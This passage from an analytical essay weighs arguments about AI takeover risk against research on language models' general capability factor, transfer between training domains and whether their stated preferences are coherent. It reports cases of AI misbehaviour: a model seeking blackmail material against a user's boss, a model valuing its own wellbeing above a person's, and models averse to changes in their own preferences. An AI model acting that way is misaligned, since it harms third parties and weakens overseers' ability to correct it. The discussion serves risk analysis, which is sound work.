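Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the thesis fails because it treats an intelligent agent as a "unitary optimizer", in which one overriding goal determines everything else. Evolution instead gave animals many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry. Different contexts trigger different mechanisms, the mechanisms often conflict, and nothing combines them into a single utility function. Heylighen considers this a strength, because when one value would lead to an extreme course of action, others counteract it. Heylighen also thinks language models absorb a similar mixture of values from human writing.

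Heylighen's first argument against convergence is that no agent could compute everything that might obstruct its plans, let alone the best way to deal with each obstacle. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game could follow 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences, and the real world has far more possibilities. A capable system therefore has to narrow its search by using learned values to judge what is relevant. When someone asks a language model to maximise paperclip production, its search covers steps that seem plausible in the light of human texts, and these don't include using people as raw material.

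That argument rules out perfect optimisers, but instrumental convergence doesn't require perfect optimisation. Chess programs beat the best human players by using shortcuts instead of examining every sequence of moves. For an agent that can't calculate the best plan, "get more money" and "keep your access" are useful shortcuts. People can't list every obstacle to their plans either, yet some of them seek power. Limited computation might even make such all-purpose means more attractive.

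The other argument is that AI has no drive to survive or dominate. Living things evolved by competing for resources, whereas people select AI systems for their usefulness. Heylighen calls these systems "allotelic", meaning that their goals come from others. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will seek power for its own sake, but the instrumental convergence argument doesn't require this. In Heylighen's own example, a model trying to help a user who is about to lose a job looks for damaging information to blackmail the user's boss. The user's goal is ordinary, and the harm comes from the means. Heylighen expects guardrails to prevent obvious cases like this one. It is less clear that learned values will prevent less familiar harmful means as well, particularly after reinforcement learning has rewarded whatever achieves a high score.

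The idea that competing values hold one another back is more persuasive. It is an answer to the simplest paperclip stories, and it fits Thorstad's remark about robbing banks. However, competing values protect against harm only if the restraining ones are active when they are needed. Heylighen notes that people who want to lose weight remember this when they are slightly hungry and forget it when they are very hungry. A model's restraint could likewise be strong in conversation but weak during a long automated task, in which case the context-dependence of its values would be part of the danger.

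### Arguments that need no single goal

Some arguments for catastrophic risk don't require a coherent agent. They rest on assumptions other than a stable goal, several of which are about people.

An erratic system can do great harm by accident. Suppose a system that manages electricity grids takes ten million actions a day, and one action in a billion causes a disaster. It will cause a disaster every hundred days on average, even though it has no hidden aims. This argument depends on people giving an unreliable system control over something important, and on its mistakes doing their damage before anyone can intervene. Context-bound skill makes people more likely to hand over that control, because operators who see a system do well in familiar conditions may conclude that it is reliable everywhere. But a system that fails at random doesn't hide its failures or resist repair. Accidents are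 therefore a better reason to expect large disasters than to expect permanent disempowerment, which would require a mistake that nobody could reverse.

Users can also supply the goal. A criminal group could start a fresh run every morning with the same instructions and yesterday's notes, so the project would keep one aim for years even if the model had none of its own. Heylighen accepts that terrorists, criminals and hackers may misuse AI in this way, and that guardrails are not guaranteed to stop them. The model only has to stay coherent through each day's work. The group must also have access to a capable model and be able to make it cooperate. If a change of role is enough to change what a model will do, its lack of fixed values makes it easier for the group to get that cooperation.

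The model may not even need to plan. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals and no understanding of politics. People spent years gathering the intelligence and planning the attack. A much more capable tool might let a small group do what now takes thousands of specialists, while the group sets the strategy and decides when to act. This argument therefore assumes that people supply the goals and plans, and that the AI is skilled enough to make up for their small numbers. Uneven skills are less of an obstacle here, since people can do the parts that the system does badly. However, a few people can supervise only so many systems at once, and their messages and purchases leave evidence for investigators. An AI that planned for itself would not have either limitation.

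A further argument draws on humanity's effect on other animals. Humans have never agreed on a single goal, and much of their effort goes into opposing one another. They have still driven many species to extinction, often without meaning to, because farmers, builders and loggers each wanted land for their own purposes. On this view, living beside something far more capable is dangerous whether or not it is unified, and a civilisation of AIs with thousands of different aims might push people aside in the same way.

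This argument assumes a very large gap in capability and a conflict over things that both sides need. It also relies on a local form of instrumental convergence, since the farmers and the loggers had different goals but wanted the same land. Its least secure assumption for now is that the stronger side's activities don't depend on the weaker side's consent. Loggers took no instructions from forest animals, whereas AI systems get their tasks, electricity and computers from people. If most AIs keep doing what their users ask, their growing demand for resources will mainly reflect what those users want, and people will keep some control over it.

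The comparison also assumes that AIs are more persistent than some critics would allow, since each farmer wants the same field next year. Short AI runs that each end with their task would need something else to provide that continuity, such as shared memory, a company or a market. Disunity could also help the weaker side. Some people protect wolves from others who would shoot them, and some AIs might likewise side with humans, but humans would then depend on what those AIs wanted.

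## Whether skill on one task goes with skill on others

Taking control of a civilisation would require many different skills, so the danger from an AI system depends partly on whether a system that excels at one task is likely to be good at others. Researchers have studied this by comparing many models' scores on many tests, and by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others.

### One number for many scores

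Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks had enough scores in common to compare in pairs, and all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise together.) The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people's test scores in 1904 and attributed it to a single general intelligence.

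Krakauer measured the strength of the pattern with principal component analysis. The method first rescales the scores so that each benchmark has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which gives the five benchmarks a total variance of 5. It then finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model, using weights whose squares add up to 1. This combination is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue. If every pair of benchmarks has the same non-negative correlation r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 4r. It ranges from 1 when the benchmarks are uncorrelated to 5 when they are perfectly correlated.

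Krakauer analysed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component, a single number for each model, captured 90% of the variance in the five scores (an eigenvalue of 4.50 out of 5). It would capture the same share if every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.875. In people, the first component usually captures 40–60%.

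A general factor across models is compatible with each model's skills being strongly context-bound, because rescaling the scores removes differences in difficulty between tasks. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on a set of written questions, and 40%, 30% and 20% when the same questions are presented as images. The two sets of scores rise exactly in step, so a single factor accounts for all of the variance, even though every model scores 50 points lower on the images.

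*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, but the ten models tested on tasks from neuropsychology did worse with images than with text. In one task, the model opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that its earlier moves have ruled out. With a full record of those moves, GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as images and 0.989 when text accompanied the images, although the text added no information about the state of the game. People with the same record averaged about 0.98.

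Newer models are still uneven across tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) covers 21 visual abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them but trailed Qwen 3.8 Max in colour perception. No model scored above 27.5% on counting, and on 62% of the counting questions every model failed.

### A disputed decline

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since early 2024, as developers began to specialise their models. The table shows how much of the variance the first component captured in each period across the four benchmarks other than graduate-level science.

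| Period | Models | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period has only four models, which is too few to support a conclusion. With random scores for four models on four benchmarks, the first component would typically capture more than half of the variance. Krakauer accepts that the figures for this period are only descriptive. The two middle periods provide better evidence. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between them, with graduate-level science added, but each period had only seven models.

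Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the scores and examines the correlations that remain. Models that are unusually good at competition mathematics for their overall level tend to be unusually good at graduate-level science too, and the same is true of programming and school arithmetic. Most of the other correlations are negative. Krakauer interprets these as trade-offs, in which a model gains strength in one area by losing it in another.

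Much of this results from the subtraction. If we compare a pupil's marks with the pupil's own average, a pupil who is above it in one subject must be below it in another. With five benchmarks that count about equally, the remaining correlations have to average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The two groups of benchmarks may be real, but the negative average is not evidence that getting better at one task makes a model worse at another.

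### What a general factor can consist of

The first principal component summarises models' scores, but it need not correspond to anything inside the models that causes those scores. Towns with good hospitals often have good schools too, because rich towns can afford both, even though no single mechanism heals patients and teaches children.

For language models, steady progress can have the same effect as wealth. Developers try to improve everything with each release, so later models tend to beat earlier ones at most things. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% of the variance in school arithmetic scores and 72% in graduate-level science scores. Two benchmarks like these would correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58, even if they had nothing else in common. When Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from every benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.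 Progress therefore explains part of the general factor, but a large part remains.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) made a similar adjustment with newer models. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 421 model configurations (one model at one reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that use tools. Zhu's main results are based on the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

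Zhu used factor analysis, which, unlike principal component analysis, considers only the variance that benchmarks share. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of this shared variance, and for 59.6% after adjusting for release date. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 percentage points to a fall of 32.7. Release date also reflects real improvements in data and training methods, so adjusting for it removes some differences in ability as well.

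Model size also accounts for part of the correlation between tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied 19 reasoning tasks on a leaderboard for open models. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Adjusting for the number of weights lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

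Kearns then fitted a model in which size affects several capabilities, and those capabilities affect scores along an S-shaped curve. This model had three large factors instead of one dominant factor, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. A version with the curve but no adjustment for size produced almost the same division (41%, 37% and 14%), so the number of large factors seems to have depended more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the treatment of size.

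Shared training data is another possible cause. Most developers train on much the same internet text, and many models are closely related. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and point out that many are variants of a small number of base models. The sample therefore provides much less evidence than the same number of independent models would. Hardy and colleagues favour a description with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. They also find that gains from increased model size on one benchmark can go with worse performance on another.

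Even a very strong general factor could come from many small, independent skills. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about human intelligence in 1916. Suppose there are 100 small skills, such as handling a negation or carrying a digit, and a model's strength at each is independent of its strength at the others. If each benchmark draws equally on a random 80 of them, two benchmarks share about 64 skills and correlate at about 64/80 = 0.8. Five such benchmarks have a first eigenvalue of about 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so one component would capture about 84% of the variance even though the models had no general ability. Skills can also help one another develop, as reading helps someone learn history, and this would produce a general factor too.

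Zhu tested whether several factors predict models' benchmark scores better than a single average does, hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For the four work-like benchmarks, the average of the other scores explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 80.8%. This improvement was small but statistically clear with linear prediction methods, which worked best. With methods based on decision trees, the single average did better. The standard rule for choosing the number of factors supported only one. One number seems to capture most of the differences between these models, and the remaining differences seem to have some structure, but not enough to establish a second distinct ability.

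Whether the general factor persists may matter more for arguments about risk than whether it comes from a common mechanism or from developers' habits. If most skills keep improving together, a model that gets better at research will probably also get better at hacking and persuasion. A dangerous combination of skills would then be less likely to stay out of reach because one of them lags far behind. But the benchmarks cover only a small part of what a takeover would involve, and skills that developers neither test nor train may not improve with the rest.

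### Training on one subject and testing on others

Developers train each model on many subjects at once, so correlations between models don't show whether learning one skill improves another. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not been through post-training. They trained each copy on 5,000 problems from one subject. The logic problems were about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on a test in every subject.

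| Training subject | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Practising logic improved mathematics almost as much as practising mathematics did, but practising mathematics did little for logic. The copy that practised logic scored 97.7% on the logic test, while the other three stayed near 30%. Only practising puzzles helped much with puzzles.

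Yang and colleagues suggest that the text the model first learned to predict contained a great deal of mathematics, so almost any reinforcement learning elicited mathematical skill it already had. If so, the model already had the mathematical ability, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, and training made it use that ability more often rather than transferring a skill from logic to mathematics.

The science scores suggest something similar. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. The copies started at 8–11%, presumably because they often failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics, the score was 19.6%, still below guessing. Much of that gain may have come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form, with little improvement in scientific reasoning.

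Training on a second subject sometimes hurt performance. A copy trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but 25.4% after further training on mathematics. A copy trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8% on science and kept its mathematical skill. Science training lowered logic scores by 5 to 8 points in either order. When Yang and colleagues mixed mathematics, science and logic problems in the same training run, however, the model scored 95.4% on logic, compared with 88.1% after training on logic alone. The harm therefore seems to come from training on science or logic without the other, rather than from the two subjects competing for the model's capacity.

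Results from other experiments differ on which subjects benefit. In the study by Yang and colleagues, mathematics gained most readily from training on other subjects, but *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found it the hardest to improve in that way. There, training on mathematics raised scores in every other subject, by as much as 25.9 points in general reasoning, while training on database queries lowered mathematics scores by 4 points. Nine of the twelve combinations improved on the original model. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that gains in other subjects varied sharply with the training subject. How well skill carries over probably depends on the starting model and the problems as well as the subjects.

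Training on one task is more likely to improve performance on another when the two are similar. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports on small models trained in six social settings. Practice at haggling in one marketplace raised the score in another from 0.174 to 0.491. Practice at arranging calendars roughly halved the score for haggling in one of the marketplaces and substantially lowered the score for job interviews. A plausible explanation is that habits suited to finding a convenient time are poorly suited to getting a good price.

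Gains on one task do not always carry over, even to similar tasks. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a standard reinforcement learning method improved models on the programming benchmarks they trained on, but the gains did not carry over to other programming benchmarks. Methods that concentrated on the model's wrong answers produced gains that did carry over, so the failure to transfer was partly due to the training method.

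*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Reinforcement learning improved their scores on four ordinary mathematics benchmarks, but the earlier stage, in which they imitated examples, did not.

Skill can also carry over from open-ended conversation to tasks with definite answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on chat, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. Improving conversation required a model that scored replies, because training with a program that only checked whether answers were correct soon stopped producing gains.

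The broadest transfer may come from learning a method. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues trained models to write and run Python code while solving mathematics problems, then tested them on subjects such as physics, biology, business and philosophy. Access to the tool alone did not help. On a test covering many subjects, a 7-billion-parameter model without this training scored 60.4% unaided and 52.3% with the tool. The trained model of the same size scored 73.6%.

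No model in that comparison was trained on the same mathematics without the tool, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from learning to use the tool. Yang and colleagues found that training on mathematics alone can raise scores in other subjects. Still, the trained model used the tool in a similar pattern across subjects, which suggests that it had learned a general way of working.

All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and most trained them on a narrow set of problems, so we can't infer how much transfer to expect when a company trains a frontier model on thousands of kinds of task. Still, logic training improved mathematics, which is evidence against the view that each skill is separate. Mathematics training also helped much less with puzzles than we would expect if one general ability were behind every skill.

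Chollet's work raises the worry that a system might quickly learn whatever a takeover required. Unrelated training seems less likely to supply a skill that the model hasn't already partly learned, but this is a weak safeguard because frontier models have learned at least something about most subjects from their training text.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

A model can have a skill and still not use it reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

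The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, which requires a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and across the variants in a family. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The weaker models were far less consistent, and one model's consistent performance was 80 percentage points below its best.

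Some of the drop comes from small chances of error adding up. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so these are not typical easy questions. The exam is therefore good evidence that elementary failures remain, but it doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use.

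Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text. This fits the results on boxes and tokens, where the models' skill depended on the format. With four tries, the best models succeeded at least once in every family, so they mostly failed by not using an ability they had.

Unreliable skill is a greater obstacle to secret plans with many steps than to attacks that are easy to repeat. A hacker who fails to break into one server can often move on to the next, so an AI doing the same work needs to succeed only occasionally. But if a single mistake would expose a plot, the AI has to get every step right.

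### Broad skill without a single aim

Scores like these are poor evidence about a model's goals. A model could do well on all twelve of Zhu's benchmarks, as it could in training, either by adopting whatever aim its instructions give it or by pursuing a lasting aim of its own that high scores would serve. A general factor would appear in a population of either kind of model.

Human test scores have a general factor, but two lawyers with equally high scores may represent opposite sides in a trial, and next year each may represent the kind of client they opposed this year. Their ability carries over from case to case, while the client sets the goal. Similarly, the model that Chen and colleagues trained carried a way of using code from mathematics to biology, and in both subjects it used the code to answer the question it was given.

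Uneven skill also doesn't show that a model has no single aim. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture would miscount them whether it was trying to please the user, earn a high score or gain influence.

Broad skill does make any aim more dangerous, even one that lasts only as long as a task. But to learn about a model's own aims, researchers need choices in which different aims lead to different answers. (The spread of bad conduct after narrow training is also a matter of values, not skill.)

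## Whether language models have consistent preferences

The most direct way to offer a model such choices is to describe two outcomes and ask which it prefers. If its answers to thousands of these questions fit one ranking, the model at least looks like a coherent agent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues found in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that the answers fit a single ranking better as models become more capable. Their study is still the main evidence that coherent preferences emerge with scale, and several later tests respond to it.

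### From pairwise choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. Some concerned the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook, and others concerned the wider world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty. Each prompt presented two descriptions as options A and B and required a one-letter answer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times because a model's answer can vary, and they presented the options in both orders. The result for each pair was the proportion of answers choosing each option, such as 80% for the kayak.

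They summarised these proportions with a Thurstonian model, which gives each option a mean utility μ and a standard deviation σ. The option's utility varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with that mean and spread, and the chooser takes whichever option happens to be higher. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the two utilities have means 1 apart and standard deviations of 1. Their difference then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, so the chooser picks the better option with probability Φ(0.71), or about 76%. With standard deviations of 0.25 the probability would be 99.8%, and with standard deviations of 3 it would be 59%. A near-even split can therefore mean that the chooser values the two options about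 equally on average, or that how much it values them fluctuates a lot.

In a Thurstonian model, whichever of two options has the higher mean utility is chosen more than half the time. If a system's preferences formed a cycle, like the academic's preferences among three contracts, any set of means would get at least one comparison wrong. Researchers can therefore test a system's coherence by checking how well the fitted utilities predict its choices.

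### More coherent with scale

The researchers tested five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at least 18 open ones, all from 2024 or earlier. Models with higher scores on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) gave more decisive answers with fewer cycles, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Random answers about three options produce a cycle 25% of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

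An expected-utility maximiser must do more than choose transitively, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They inferred each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the expected utility of its prizes. The two figures were closer in more capable models, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should equal a probability-weighted average of the utilities of each possible Democratic candidate winning. The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest inferred utility more than 60% of the time.

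Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This fits the instrumental convergence thesis, since Bostrom lists keeping one's goals unchanged among the convergent means. But the models were only comparing descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

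### What the order of the options can hide

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" regardless of which option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000, in either order. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as GPT-4o's way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows no other. They count such answers as a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices not used in the fitting, across a wide range of models.

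The better fit shows that the habit of answering "A" can be separated from the ranking, not that the model is indifferent. A language model computes a score for each letter, and each point of difference between two scores multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose a model's preference for the car adds 1 to the score of whichever letter stands for the car, while a habit adds 3 to the score of "A". When the car is option A, it leads by 4 and the model picks it 98% of the time. When the money is option A, the money leads by 3 − 1 = 2 and the model picks it 88% of the time. Over the two orders, the model picks the car 55% of the time on average and looks almost indifferent. Averaging the scores instead of the choices cancels out the habit and leaves the car with a lead of (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which corresponds to picking it 73% of the time.

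A model that always answers "A" could also have one of Thornley's preferential gaps without the test revealing it. The steps to $10,000 and $1,000 are too large to distinguish a gap from indifference, and a prompt that allows only "A" or "B" gives the model no way to report a gap.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) studied order effects in a narrower setting. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and risk, by answering with a single letter and no reasoning. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. A model with no bias toward either letter would have split its choices evenly.

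Buchanan and Foster then cancelled out the label effect, as in the example of the car, and tested several axioms. Every model always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. When a model's choices in two comparisons implied an order among three portfolios, its choice in the third comparison agreed with that order at least 95% of the time for eleven models and 86% of the time for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The models did much worse when a third portfolio, inferior to both of the others, was added to the menu, which should not have changed the odds between the first two. On a scale where 1 means no change, the twelve models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. GPT-4o scored 0.30, which corresponds to the odds shifting by a factor of 5.7. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not.

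All twelve models were averse to risk, the most averse nearly four times as much as the least. Buchanan and Foster also found that a developer can set a model's risk aversion. They fine-tuned a small Llama model towards a risk aversion of 0.0045 on their scale, and measured 0.0046 on portfolios it had not seen in training.

Averaging removes a nuisance when the thing that varies is the order of the options. When it is the model's instructions or its task, averaging may remove the very inconsistency that critics of the coherent-agent picture predict. The factory AI that wants premium parts in the morning and standard parts in the afternoon would choose each half the time overall. Anyone who pooled its answers would record indifference, although it has a strong preference at every hour of the day. (A reversal need not be an inconsistency, either. If one wording leads a model to answer for itself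 and another leads it to answer for its user, it is answering two different questions.)

Mazeika and colleagues compared some variations separately, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and embedded the questions in long software-engineering logs. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. This is good evidence that the rankings are not accidents of wording, at least for those two models. However, none of the variations gave the model a different role or a different stake in the outcome.

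Utilities can also correlate strongly between contexts even when many pairs of outcomes switch order, because the 500 outcomes range from an asteroid impact to a gift of $10. Suppose average utilities have a standard deviation of 1 across outcomes, and each context shifts every utility at random with a standard deviation of 0.3. The utilities in two contexts would correlate at about 0.92, but two outcomes whose averages differ by 0.3 would rank in opposite orders in the two contexts about 36% of the time.

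### Choosing a task and then doing it

The rankings so far are stated preferences. They record which outcome the model picks when asked, and its answers have no consequences. A revealed preference shows in a choice whose consequences the chooser experiences. People's stated and revealed preferences often differ, as when someone claims to prefer documentaries but watches game shows.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten developers choose between two tasks and begin work on the one they chose. In the first experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. In the second, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions were real ones from Quora. In the third, they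 chose between two pieces of professional work from GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations.

The choices followed clear patterns. For tasks with the same output length, models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and more capable models showed this tendency more strongly. Models also avoided questions where they judged that an honest answer would be unwelcome. When the choice would otherwise have been even, they rejected such a question about 86% of the time.

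One result links what models write freely to which questions they prefer. The researchers let models write whatever they liked, then composed questions that would call for similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all nine categories of real ones. But what models do when left alone also depends on the setting. When they could only write, 84% of their essays were contemplative, and the most common subjects were memory and attention. With a terminal and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The wider choice of activities could explain this difference even if the models' preferences stayed the same.

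Wang and colleagues only partly replicated the link between capability and coherence. On the Quora-style questions, cycles became rarer as models' scores on a general capability index rose (a correlation of −0.67). But the researchers randomised the order of the options and counted cycles in the raw choices, so a model that always picked the first option would produce cycles about 25% of the time, however well it could rank the questions. Some models came close to this. On the GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1. The average bias corresponded to odds of about 1.8 to 1 for models that reasoned before answering and 11 to 1 for models that didn't.

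Without the most biased models, the correlation was still −0.60 for the questions but only −0.25 for the GDPval tasks, which is indistinguishable from chance with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include the most biased models, because choices that depend on order are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if the concern is exploitation, since a trader can decide which offer to list first. The figures without those models seem to be better evidence of what a model wants, because a model can habitually choose the first option without having any aim that the choice serves.

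Choices in these experiments have real but slight consequences. A model has to answer the question it picks, but gives up nothing else. It also states its choice before starting work, when prompted for its preference.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A model that wants an outcome might be expected to work harder when good work would bring that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices in four areas: political policies, and saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the preferences were highly coherent by this standard.

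Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three language models judged which entry was better without knowing which outcome each would fund. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference.

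| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won (ties excluded) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" at the task | "Skilled" at the task | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so it is compatible with no effect. Larger gaps in utility made no difference either. The prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason first did not change the result for essays, the only task on which Zhou and Ackerman tried it. They conclude that coherent choices should not count as evidence that a preference motivates a model or affects what it does elsewhere.

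The result is strong evidence against one natural reading of *Utility Engineering*, that a fitted utility works like a desire. It is weaker evidence that the preferences do nothing. A conscientious translator works equally hard for clients she likes and clients she dislikes, and developers probably train models to do the same. A system could also pursue an aim through what it recommends or refuses, without performing better on tasks that serve that aim. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

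The models seem to have taken the promised outcomes into account, because harmful ones made their work worse. For the harmful outcomes, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose. A value that training has directly reinforced may therefore affect a model's work when a ranking inferred from its choices does not. The seven models did not include the newest frontier models, which might behave differently.

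### Separating preferences from imperfect decisions

A poor decision can also look like a preference. A model that contributes little to a shared fund over several rounds may prefer to maximize only its own earnings, but it may also have failed to account for later rounds, repeated its last move by default or answered at random.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) jointly estimates what a model values and how it decides. The estimates of what it values cover the weight it gives to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between them and an environmental outcome. The estimates of how it decides cover how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat itself and how often it chooses at random. The method finds the combinations that make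 the observed choices most probable. Varying the scenarios helps to separate the explanations. For example, short-sightedness can't explain low contributions in a single-round game, because there is no later round to consider.

Three open models of about 30 billion parameters played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy was stated in the prompt. In the public goods game, each player receives 10 tokens a round and can contribute any number of them. A contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor, but more than one to the two players combined. Suppose it returns 0.5 to the contributor and 0.9 to the partner, and has no effect on the environment. By contributing it, the model loses 0.5 on balance and the partner gains 0.9. A model that weighs both payoffs equally values this at (−0.5 + 0.9)/2 = +0.2 and contributes, while one that counts only its own payoff keeps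 the token. In the second game, the players contribute to avert a collective loss, and in the third, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse.

The same models also took 15 one-off tests, mostly ones that economists and psychologists use to measure concern for others and for the environment. Without any instructions about what to value, all three models weighed their partner's payoff about equally with their own in these tests. But in every game, they gave the partner's payoff almost no weight. They also cared less about the environment in the games. The difference remained in the final rounds, where the models earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted. Imperfect planning can't explain this, because there was nothing left to plan in those rounds.

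The estimates were not useless outside the setting that produced them. Abels and colleagues report that a model of behaviour fitted to one game retained some predictive value in the others. This suggests that the games shared something that the tests missed, perhaps a tendency to treat anything that looks like a game as something to win. Explicit instructions didn't remove the variation. Told to value only the environment, the models gave it an average weight of 0.985 in the collective-loss game but 0.423 in the shared-resource game. (In the second game, restraint can also raise a player's own earnings, which may make the two motives harder to tell apart.)

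### What the risk argument needs from a preference

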